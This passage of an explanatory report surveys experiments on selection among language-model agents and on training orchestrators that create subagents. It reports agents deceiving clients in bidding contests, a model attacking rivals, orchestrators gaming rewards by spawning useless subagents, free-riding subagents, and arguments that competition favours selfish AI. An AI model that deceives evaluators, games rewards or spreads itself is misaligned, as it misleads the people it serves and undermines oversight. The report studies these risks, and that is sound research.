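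| Separating workers from reproducers | Whose changes can be inherited | Workers did 99 percent of the dirty work in the organisms of Goldsby and colleagues | Workers' lessons are lost | Workers multiply during a long run, or their text gets into the masters |

Group selection needs teams that differ, so it conflicts with exact copying, which prevents new differences from arising. Organisms can also exploit the timing of group selection. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, the system compared groups at regular intervals, and organisms evolved to time their work to these comparisons. Similarly, a company that judged its teams every Friday might get careful work mainly on Fridays, so it would do better to choose the day at random.

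## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

Researchers have tried most of these measures only on digital organisms or simulated molecules. Since 2024, several groups have also put language-model agents under competitive pressure. They often call this "evolution", but they mean different things by it. Some researchers copy the agents that do well and remove others, which is selection. Some let each agent rewrite its own instructions. Others measure payoffs and calculate what a population would do.

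### A market that charges for tokens

Pilgrim and colleagues published the clearest test in October 2026, in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each run lasted 25 rounds and had 20 agents, which all used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In every round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

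Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the program removed it. To replace it, the program picked one of the five agents with the highest profit per round and had Sonnet rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

The researchers ran two markets and a neutral condition ten times each. In the first market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the second, errors cost nothing but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. The neutral condition had no money, and each round the program removed two agents at random and copied random survivors.

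| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founders with descendants at the end | Share of the largest family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fined for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charged for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, although the market did not directly reward or penalize it. Sonnet gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working, which uses more tokens. The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral runs, so selection did not create the link. The fall in accuracy was an indirect response to selection on token use, as described by Lande's equation.

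The evolved prompts are easy to read. Late prompts in the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while late prompts in the other market include "Double-check your calculations".

### What the neutral runs rule out

Even without selection, prompts could change if Sonnet tends to add or remove certain things when it rewrites them (the second term of the Price equation). The neutral runs estimate this bias, because random removal and copying give no trait an advantage.

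Accuracy in the neutral runs rose to 67 percent, but with only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant. If rewriting has a bias, it is probably towards longer working and more correct answers. Accuracy fell under the token market, so bias in the rewriting can't explain the collapse.

The evidence from the market with fines is weaker. Final accuracy was significantly higher than in the neutral runs, but token use was not, so rewriting alone might account for the longer answers. It may also account for some of the gain in accuracy. Subtracting the neutral result wouldn't show how much, because the neutral runs had about 48 replacements each and the runs with fines only about 19.

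In 8 of the 10 token runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral runs, which had almost the same number of replacements, so turnover alone doesn't explain it. The payment rule probably does, because an agent that writes 300 tokens loses 200 units a round and is bankrupt after about five rounds, while one that writes fewer than 100 can never go bankrupt. Most founders would therefore have failed at around the same time, and the few that wrote little would have supplied nearly all the new prompts.

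None of this required intent. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about the payment rule. The agents also had no information about the possibility of bankruptcy, no memory, and no feedback. An audit would not have found an agent that planned to give careless answers.

The researchers chose two traits they expected to be linked, and they used a pilot to adjust the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction. They tested only one model and one kind of task. The agents never interacted, so the experiment resembles selective breeding in which the breeder selects for the wrong trait.

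A breeder who noticed the problem could fine agents for errors as well as charging them for tokens. Going by the final averages, accurate agents used 283 more tokens per answer than silent ones but made 0.84 fewer errors, so a fine of more than about 340 units per error would have favoured accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a market with both the charge and the fine as a follow-up.

### Bidders that rewrite their own strategies

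Agents can adapt without selection when they have information about which behaviors succeed. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and limitations. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bidders' statements, and an auditor, which compared those statements with the profiles. After a contest, a bidder reviewed what had happened and rewrote its instructions.

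Each bidder rewrote its strategy only once, and none reproduced or disappeared, so no population evolved, despite the title. The table shows the results when the instructions didn't mention deception.

| Model | Contests won, before and after | Sessions with a falsehood | Turns with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 52% to 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 40% to 60% |
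| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 44% to 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 64% to 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 54% to 70% |

All six models already deceived the client in most sessions before they revised anything, and the revisions made deception somewhat more frequent. The share of contests won rose much more than the share of turns with a falsehood, so some of the improvement may have come from better sales pitches.

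Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that a few individuals using another strategy could not spread in a population of deceivers. Their experiment doesn't test this. A test would require placing a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones, copying the winners for many rounds and checking whether honesty spread.

When Ying and colleagues told bidders to prioritise honesty in their revisions, Gemini went on to win every contest. They argue that honest bidders can win if they put more effort into persuasion, but they measure this effort by the number of deceptive claims per session. Under honesty guidance, Gemini and Kimi told falsehoods in fewer turns but made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without guidance. These bidders were not honest by the auditor's count, so we can infer little from the result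 about how truly honest bidders would do.

The researchers also took strategies that bidders had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with strategies developed under instructions to deceive. Qwen won 67 percent of the time with an honesty-guided strategy, far more than the 11 to 22 percent that bidders won without revision.

Bidders in these contests benefited from lying because the client could never check their claims and the winner never had to do the work. In terms of Harris's model, deceiving the evaluator increased success and had no downside. If a company hired agents based on their own descriptions and copied the ones it hired, the agents would have the same incentive to lie, and selection would favor those that did.

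Pilgrim and colleagues describe a related result by Yingtao Tian, in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two sellers, who used it to coordinate their prices. Here too, the strategies changed without any agent being replaced.

### When users copy successful set-ups

Selection can also act through the people who use agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of assistant. Each user had a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, either collective or selfish. Each model had already written 512 strategies for each attitude in each game and turned them into code, so the simulation ran without further model calls.

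In every generation, users played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user and was more likely to copy that user's set-up if that user had earned more. The selection pressure was moderate, in that a user with the lowest possible score copied one with the highest possible score 73 percent of the time, and a user with the highest score copied one with the lowest 27 percent of the time. Occasional random changes to the model or the attitude maintained some variety. The results below are from after 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from 0 percent at the group's worst possible total to 100 percent at its best.

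| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player can contribute one unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among all players. A contributor gets half a unit back in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

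Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Collective users sometimes fill a random group of four, and then do well, but they almost never fill a random group of 64. Group selection is probably only part of the explanation, because under the rule for teams given earlier, doubling the contributions would favour unconditional contributors only in groups of fewer than two. The programs also respond to what others did in the previous round, so a group of collective programs can keep cooperating for all 20 rounds, and programs that stop contributing when others stop limit their losses to selfish ones.

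The choice of model mattered too. Gemini set-ups made up 84 percent of users in the resource game with groups of four, split almost equally between collective and selfish attitudes. Gemini's programs sustained the resource fairly well in small groups with either attitude, so the high welfare there was not mainly the result of collective instructions. In groups of 64, GPT with a selfish attitude made up 65 percent of the population in the public goods game and 80 percent in the collective risk game.

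The simulated users knew only how well others were doing. They had no brand loyalty and could switch without penalty, and their agents could neither communicate nor identify one another. Real users differ in all these ways, so the simulation shows the direction of change that imitation produces in such games but not how fast a real market would change.

### Why cooperation does better in pairs

Earlier experiments with pairs of players had more encouraging results. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

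*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. In a population of 12, a program copied one player at a time, favouring those with high scores, and the copy replaced a random player. This continued until all the players had the same attitude. Selection therefore acted between players, but each copy inherited only an attitude, and the program drew a new strategy with that attitude for every match.

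When cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies started equally common, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. Aggressive strategies took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance.

Aggressive programs did badly because the others retaliated. When GPT-5.4 Mini's standard strategies were paired, an aggressive player and a cooperative one each averaged about 1.1 points per round, while two cooperative players each averaged 3. Retaliation works in pairs because it harms only the player who defected, whereas withholding cooperation in an anonymous group of 64 harms everyone. This difference may well explain why the two lines of research disagree, though Zúñiga Bolívar leaves the question open.

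When each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, aggression became more successful in all 12 combinations, presumably because accidental defections also provoked retaliation. With the same error rate, aggressive players that started with 8 of the 12 places took over in 52 to 77 percent of runs, compared with the 67 percent expected by chance.

Better strategies could also weaken the advantage of cooperative players. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, its aggressive players' earnings rose from 61 to 91 percent of what cooperative players earned, and the share of runs in which aggressive players took over rose from 2 to 23 percent.

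A model can also limit which variants arise. In the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about scientists sharing their findings, so the researchers had to change the scenario to commercial engineering.

### Calculating which programs would win

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used the model Kimi K2 to write programs with three objectives. Payoff-maximisers sought points, cooperative agents sought points without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and deceptive agents could mislead opponents through their code.

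The researchers paired the three types and recorded their average payoffs. They did not run a population. Instead, they put the payoffs into the replicator equation,

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[(A\mathbf{x})_i - \mathbf{x}^{T}A\mathbf{x}\right],$$

where $x_i$ is the share of type $i$ and the table $A$ holds the payoff of each type against each other type. The first term in the brackets is the type's average payoff and the second is the average for the whole population. A type therefore gains share whenever it does better than average.

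The outcome depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population was stable, and so was an all-deceptive one. As a hypothetical example of how both can be stable, suppose cooperators earn 3 against one another and 1 against deceivers, while deceivers earn 2 against anyone. Cooperators then earn more than deceivers only if they make up more than half the population, so whichever type starts in the majority takes over.

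In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Payoff-maximisers eliminated both cooperative and deceptive agents, whatever the starting mixture. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because a program that reciprocates cooperation is easy to write, while the Coin Game also requires planning movements.

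Even agents told to deceive did not clearly outperform their opponents in either game. This contrasts with the bidding contests, possibly because an opponent in an open-source game can read the deceptive program and observe its earlier moves, while the bidding client had to take every claim on trust.

The calculation assumes that the three types never change and that their payoffs, averaged over ten runs, are exact. It also leaves out the chance effects that matter in small populations.

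### The donor game of 2024

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes one of the first experiments of this kind. Twelve agents took turns giving away some of their resources, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave. No two agents met more than once, so a donor could benefit only if others rewarded its reputation. After each game, the richest half survived. The program replaced the rest with new agents, which read the survivors' strategies and modified them. Each run lasted ten generations.

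Selection acted between agents, but the agents were also told that the best half would survive. Cooperation increased in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it declined with GPT-4o. The initial level of cooperation seems to have affected the outcome, since first-generation donations averaged 50 to 54 percent in the three Claude runs where cooperation increased and 44 and 47 percent in the other two.

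Donors normally saw up to three steps of information about reputation: what the recipient had last given, what that recipient's partner had given before, and so on. Claude's gains were smaller when donors saw only one step.

The researchers also tried letting donors pay to punish recipients. Claude agents ended up richer with this option, although they used it in only 0.06 percent of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent and ended up much poorer.

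Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A bias in how each model rewrites advice could therefore cause much of the difference between the models. Pilgrim's group added its neutral condition to separate the effects of selection from those of this bias.

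### Agents that choose to reproduce

In all the experiments described so far, a program written by the researchers determines which agents reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let the agents decide whether to reproduce. They based their simulation on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. An agent used one unit of energy to stay still and two to move, gained 50 from each food source, and died when its energy ran out. It could use 150 units to create an offspring.

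When food was plentiful, agents using GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, though their instructions listed reproduction as an available action. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps, which made the experiment expensive, so in later runs the researchers allowed reproduction only when there were fewer than 60 agents.

Every agent in a run had the same model and system prompt, as in the tree of identical subagents, so the design included no inherited differences for selection to act on. Agents varied in how much energy they saved before reproducing, but the design had no mechanism for passing these habits to their offspring.

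Models differed widely. In trials with two starving agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked the other agent 83 percent of the time, while two Claude models never attacked. Adding a sentence that told GPT-4o it was a player in a simulation game reduced its attack rate to 17 percent. If agents running different models shared a world and their offspring ran the same model as their parents, selection could act on such differences. In this experiment, though, the behaviour came from the models' training and the wording of the prompt.

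*TerraLingua* (2026) adds inheritance. Each agent's prompt contains its personality scores, including one for honesty and one for dominance. Agents live for at most 100 steps and can use energy to reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's scores with random changes. Runs start with 20 agents and last up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans. Agents can also write notes that remain in the world after they die, which gives the population a second kind of inheritance.

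Sharing energy was common in every condition, while conflict, deception and killing were rare. In one case of deception, an agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep others away. The researchers link the overall friendliness to developers training language models to be cooperative.

How the agents behaved is a separate question from whether selection changed their inherited scores. A weak effect of selection on the scores would also be hard to detect, because the changes introduced at birth are large. Each score has a 50% chance of changing at every birth, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Over seven or eight generations, these changes alone would add about as much variation as there was among the founders.

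One comparison in *TerraLingua* shows that a designer's goal can conflict with a population's survival. Agents prompted to be creative produced 9.6 notes and other objects each, compared with 5.3 under the standard prompt, but their populations died out after an average of 108 steps, compared with 1,671 under the standard prompt. If prompts were heritable and competed in the same world, one that gets more creative work out of each agent could therefore lose to one whose agents leave more descendants.

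How reproduction is limited also affects behaviour. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares a world in which agents die if they fail to find resources with one in which all survive but must compete for mates. Attacks disappeared in the second world. The paper's explanation is that attacking a potential mate is counterproductive. If so, the agents responded directly to the new rules, and the change did not require selection.

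### What the experiments have not tested

| Experiment | Population | Length | What could change behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | 20 agents | 25 rounds | Selection between agents |
| Ying and colleagues | Pairs of bidders | One revision | Each agent's own revision |
| Willis and colleagues, 2026 | 512 simulated users | 2,000 generations | Selection between set-ups, through imitation |
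| Zúñiga Bolívar | 12 players | Until one attitude was left | Selection between attitudes |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | None | None | Calculated from payoffs |
| Vallinder and Hughes | 12 agents | 10 generations | Selection between agents, and their revisions of advice |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Up to 60 agents | 1,000 steps | Agents' responses to their surroundings |
| *TerraLingua* | 20 agents at the start | Up to 3,000 steps | Inherited scores, shared notes and agents' responses |

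Most of the runs are very short. The 30 runs of the market experiment produced about 1,150 new agents in total. In Tierra, the single mutation that creates the 45-instruction parasite occurs only once in 5,000 to 12,500 offspring. The imitation experiment ran much longer, for 2,000 generations, but the models had written all the strategies beforehand, so no new ones could appear. Language models make larger and more purposeful changes than random mutation does, so they may need fewer births to find an exploit, but only longer runs can show how many.

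Cost is one obstacle, though perhaps a manageable one. A ten-generation run of the donor game cost $10.21 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. At those prices, a run as large as the Avida experiments on mutation rates, with 3,600 agents and 15,000 generations, would cost about $4.6 million with Claude and about $40,000 with Gemini.

There is also little evidence about agents that decide to reproduce. In the two simulations where they do, the agents gather food on a grid. Their offspring inherit either nothing, by design, or a list of scores. These agents don't resemble ones that edit their own instructions, do useful work and create other agents to help. Hintze's models do write the material their offspring inherit, but Hintze considers lineages of language models competing for computing power and energy "still far off".

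None of these set-ups could have produced a parasite like Tierra's, because no agent could use another's means of reproduction. The agents in the token market never interacted. Selfish players in the games live off others' contributions, which makes them closer to cheaters than to parasites. Energy theft in *TerraLingua* is more like parasitism, since a thief could spend what it stole on offspring.

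The measures that limited exploitation on the older platforms remain almost untested on language-model agents. Comparing groups of 4 and 64 gives some evidence about group size. The closest thing to a test of isolation is a condition in *TerraLingua* in which agents could write notes but not read anyone's. Populations in this condition lasted longer, 2,251 steps on average, but agents shared less and were more aggressive than in any other condition. Blocking access to shared material seems to have also removed a basis for cooperation.

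The token market would be a good place to test other measures, since its harmful outcome appears reliably within 25 rounds. For example, researchers could lock the line "show your working" into every prompt and let Sonnet rewrite the rest. If accuracy still collapsed, they could read the surviving prompts to see how the editable part counteracted the locked line.

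## Orchestrators trained to create subagents

In the token market, a fixed program decided when to create an agent. In many working systems, a language model decides this during a task, and developers have begun training models to decide well. One known failure of this training is an orchestrator that creates many subagents with nothing useful to do. This resembles the spread of a variant that multiplies to its designer's detriment, but it has a different cause.

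### How a subagent starts and finishes

In Claude Code, each agent template describes when to use it. Anthropic explains that the model delegates tasks that match a description. The new subagent starts with the template's system prompt, a few details such as the current folder and, in most cases, the project's file of standing instructions. It returns a summary when it finishes, and the user can limit how many turns it takes.

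Some systems let subagents create their own subagents. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, allows this to a depth of three levels, where the software disables the tools for creating more. A user can also resume a finished subagent with a new prompt, which extends its run without creating a new subagent. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which the orchestrator only writes tasks. Ordinary software assigns the tasks to subagents and creates at most 16 subagents per question.

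Having an orchestrator direct subagents suits current models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined request and reply. They do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that agents without assigned roles avoided big tasks and made small, safe changes. It then separated the roles of planner, executor and worker.

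### How large the teams are

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler at a cost of $20,000. Teams have grown since. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) collects the figures that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for its Kimi models. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes two Anthropic teams that wrote computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem.

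| Team | Agents | Reported length of work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, C compiler | 16 | Nearly 2,000 sessions |
| Kimi K2.5 | Up to 100 subagents | Up to 1,500 steps |
| Kimi K2.6 | Up to 300 subagents | Up to 4,000 steps |
| Anthropic, first Fermat proof | Dozens | 11 days |
| Anthropic, second Fermat proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours |

The second Fermat team had one lead and 999 helpers. The lead divided up the work but didn't create the helpers, because the researchers had fixed the size of the team in advance. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. The agents claimed tasks and exchanged notes through a shared database, and submitted their proofs to a common store where a program checked them.

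This team used a third as many output tokens as the first and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. It also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project, so the larger number of agents can't be the only reason for the difference. With 1,000 members, the team was more than a quarter the size of a typical Avida population, but it had only one generation, while Avida populations reproduce for thousands.

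### The reward that trained Kimi's orchestrator

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a model to create subagents. The team trained only the orchestrator and ran the subagents on saved versions of the model from earlier in training, with their weights fixed. It kept them fixed partly because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent made the mistake.

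The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} .$$

The performance term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, scores the final result. The parallelism term, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. The completion term, $r_{\text{finish}}$, rewards it when subagents complete their assigned subtasks. The weights on the last two terms, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on performance.

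The parallelism term addresses what the team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An untrained orchestrator may divide work badly and get worse results than it would working alone. Training on performance then discourages delegation before the orchestrator has practiced enough to benefit from it.

But a reward for creating subagents can lead the orchestrator to create them for no purpose, which Moonshot's team calls spurious parallelism. In Moonshot's report, the parallelism term rewards creation itself, so the training needs other safeguards. Zhang instead describes the term as a reward for genuine speedup, which would be harder to exploit.

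One safeguard is to limit the work by its critical steps, which measure how long a job takes when agents work at the same time. The job consists of stages. In each stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps and subagent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

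Suppose the task is to read 60 documents, at one step each. An orchestrator working alone needs 60 steps. If it gives 15 documents to each of four subagents, it needs one step to create them, 15 for them to read in parallel and one to combine the results, for a total of 17. If one subagent gets 45 documents and the others get five each, the total is 47. If the orchestrator creates 20 subagents but gives them no documents, it saves nothing, because it still has to read all 60 itself.

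### Why useless subagents pay

An example with invented rewards shows how the safeguards work. Suppose an orchestrator that works alone earns an average performance reward of 0.60, while one that divides the reading among four subagents averages 0.55 because it isn't yet good at combining their results. An orchestrator also earns 0.02 for each subagent it creates, plus a completion bonus of 0.50 times the share of subtasks completed. If it needs more than 40 critical steps, it gets no performance reward.

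| What the orchestrator does | Performance and creation bonus | Completion bonus added | Step limit added | Both bonuses at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything itself | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Divides the reading among 4 subagents | 0.63 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| Gives 20 subagents vague tasks they can't finish, then reads everything itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Tells 20 subagents to reply "done", then reads everything itself | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0 |

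Without any bonus, working alone earns a higher reward than dividing the work (0.60 versus 0.55). The creation bonus reverses this, but creating 20 useless subagents earns even more. The completion bonus makes genuinely dividing the work earn more than handing out vague tasks, but it also rewards trivial tasks, so its effect depends on what counts as a subtask. The step limit removes the advantage of assigning trivial tasks, because an orchestrator that does all the reading itself runs out of steps.

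The step limit isn't enough if the creation bonus is uncapped. An orchestrator that told 40 subagents to reply "done" would earn 1.30, again more than the 1.13 for dividing the work. Reducing the bonuses to zero solves this, provided training lasts long enough for the orchestrator to unlearn any bad behavior they encouraged. Zhang notes that Moonshot hasn't published its schedule for reducing them.

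Critical steps also leave out most of the computation. Once the bonuses are gone, an orchestrator that creates four useful subagents gets the same reward whether or not it also creates 50 idle ones, as long as the idle ones finish first and creating them takes no extra steps. A company that pays for every token would also need to penalize the orchestrator for total work.

The trained system did well on tasks that suit parallel work. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, *Kimi K2.5* reports a score of 78.4 percent with subagents and 60.6 percent without. On a test of broad searches, the system reached a given quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast with subagents as without.

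### Subagents that free-ride on a shared reward

Other developers also train the subagents. If every member of a team receives the same reward, a subagent that contributes almost nothing gets as much credit as the others. Zhang lists this as a recurring failure of this kind of training.

Shared rewards are also a noisy measure of what each agent contributed. Suppose a team succeeds about half the time, and one subagent's effort raises the team's chance of success by two percentage points. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 5,000 runs with the effort and 5,000 without it. If the effort raised the chance by 20 points, about 50 of each would be enough. When effort has only a small effect on the shared reward, even a small reward for using fewer tokens can train subagents to be idle.

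One remedy is to reward each subagent for the difference it made. The simplest way is to compare the team's result with and without that subagent, but if two subagents can each find the answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages a member's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. Whichever of the two subagents joins first makes the difference, and each joins first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Zhang cites a method called SHARP that uses this idea.

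Kimi's subagents couldn't learn to free-ride, because their weights were fixed. The drawback is that they couldn't learn to be better subagents either.

### When extra subagents help

Gao and colleagues tested orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 33 points as an orchestrator and 24 alone. It gained most on questions about long collections of documents, scoring 40 with subagents and 16 without. It did worse with subagents at downloading sets of files (34 against 40) and at finding the causes of software failures (2.0 against 3.2). As an orchestrator, Haiku could also assign work to other models, which may account for some of the gains.

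Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi also came ninth of the ten orchestrators in average score. Kimi's tendency to run many subagents could be left over from the creation bonus, but the evidence is weak because the test used different software from Kimi's training and orchestrators couldn't use tools themselves. Across the models, the weakest skill was combining the subagents' results.

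*ArcticSwarm* makes a fairer comparison by holding the number of tokens constant. On 830 research questions, its teams were right 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for a majority vote among independent runs of the same model. Its agents post findings to a shared board, but the orchestrator can stop a subagent from reading the board while it searches. When Yoon and colleagues removed this restriction, teams kept a wrong first answer in 32 percent of runs, up from 22 percent, and accuracy fell by 3.8 points. This is some evidence that isolation helps language-model agents, though here it helped by limiting the spread of mistakes, and no agent was exploiting another.

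Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several companies' systems, a single agent with skill files often produced better results than a design with subagents, often faster and at lower cost. It recommends subagents when too much accumulated text measurably worsens the main agent's performance, when tasks can run in parallel, or when one agent struggles to choose tools or handle conflicting instructions.

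### Why this training is not evolution among subagents

In Kimi's training, an orchestrator's habit of creating idle subagents would come from gradient updates to one set of weights, not from a lineage that evolved to multiply. The idle subagents would leave no descendants, and the orchestrator would learn the same habit if the system deleted each subagent right after counting it. Kimi's subagents ran on older versions of the model than the orchestrator did, so they resembled its ancestors more than its offspring.

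The Price equation can still describe this training, as it did in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, but the population would be the orchestrator's possible responses, not its subagents.

If the weights stay fixed after training, the habit gets no stronger however many subagents the orchestrator creates, whereas the careless notes file B became more common every round. Deleting idle subagents doesn't remove a trained habit, so the developer has to correct the reward and train again, or restrict the orchestrator from outside. In an evolving population, removing every copy of a harmful variant eliminates it, at least until it arises again.

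### Where a lineage can start

A lineage needs inherited material that outlives the subagent, and several current systems keep some.

Notes in the Fermat team's shared database remained available after the task that produced them ended, and any of the 1,000 agents could use them. Competing methods could therefore have spread at different rates within the run, although Martin and colleagues did not set out to measure this. People chose the 47 lemmas that passed from one project to the next, and a computer had checked their proofs, whereas a note such as "skip the slow test" would have no comparable check.

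Skill files can last much longer than subagents. When a company follows Anthropic's advice and replaces subagents with skills, it creates fewer agents but relies more on text that later agents will reuse. If it keeps several versions of a skill and copies the ones that seem to work, selection can act on the skills even though only one agent runs at a time. The number of subagents is therefore a poor measure of how easily a system can evolve.

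Agent templates can change quickly, too. Anthropic says Claude Code picks up an edited template within a few seconds and uses it for the next delegation. It recommends that teams keep project templates under version control and improve them together. Because the model chooses among templates by their descriptions, a template described as suiting every task might get more work than a better one with a modest description. If the company then kept and copied its most-used templates, selection would favour exaggerated descriptions, much as the bidding contests rewarded false claims.

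Claude Code also has features that could limit such changes. An organization can install its own templates, which override others of the same name. In non-interactive runs, a user can append the same text to the system prompt of every subagent, including nested ones, which would be one way to keep a safety rule from being changed.

*SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest lineages, in a system that improves programs using an orchestrator and a changing set of coding agents. For each new agent, the orchestrator chooses a starting point, usually either the original program or a version that an earlier agent finished. The new agent works on its own copy and, before it finishes, adds a summary of its approach and its score to a findings file. Its successors inherit this file along with the program, and some also inherit the full conversation of the agent before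 them.

These branches meet all three conditions for selection. They differ, later agents inherit their contents, and the orchestrator gives some of them more successors than others. The orchestrator, a language model, acts as the breeder. It can also merge several branches, so a program can have more than one parent.

Keeping the branches separate seems to preserve variety. Virk and colleagues report that agents with a shared memory tend to abandon their own ideas once one of them finds a better solution. Their system beat one shared-memory system on 10 of 15 tasks and tied on two, though they ran each method only once per task. In a separate test with 60 attempts per run, an orchestrator that chose which branches to extend beat the best fixed arrangement of agents on four of five tasks. The orchestrator used a stronger model than the agents, but it could only choose branches, not suggest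 ideas.

If an agent found a way to raise its score without improving the program and recorded it in the findings file, its successors would inherit the trick. The agents could use the scoring program but not read its code, which makes such tricks harder to find. Each run in the main comparison also ended after $50 of spending, and the next task started from a new baseline program. A company that carried the findings from one task to the next would give these lineages much longer to evolve.

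## The dispute over whether AI agents will evolve like digital organisms

The lineages in SwarmResearch are short, and people set the score that its agents try to raise. Researchers disagree about what will happen as such lineages last longer and more people run them. Some expect competition to produce AI systems that harm people as they spread, much as Tierra's parasites harmed their hosts. Others compare AI to dogs, which people bred to be obedient.

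### Competition as natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. He reasons that competition between companies and between countries may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own information spread, often while harming others. The behaviour need not be intentional. The careless notes file B would count as selfish, since it spreads while harming the bug-fixing company.

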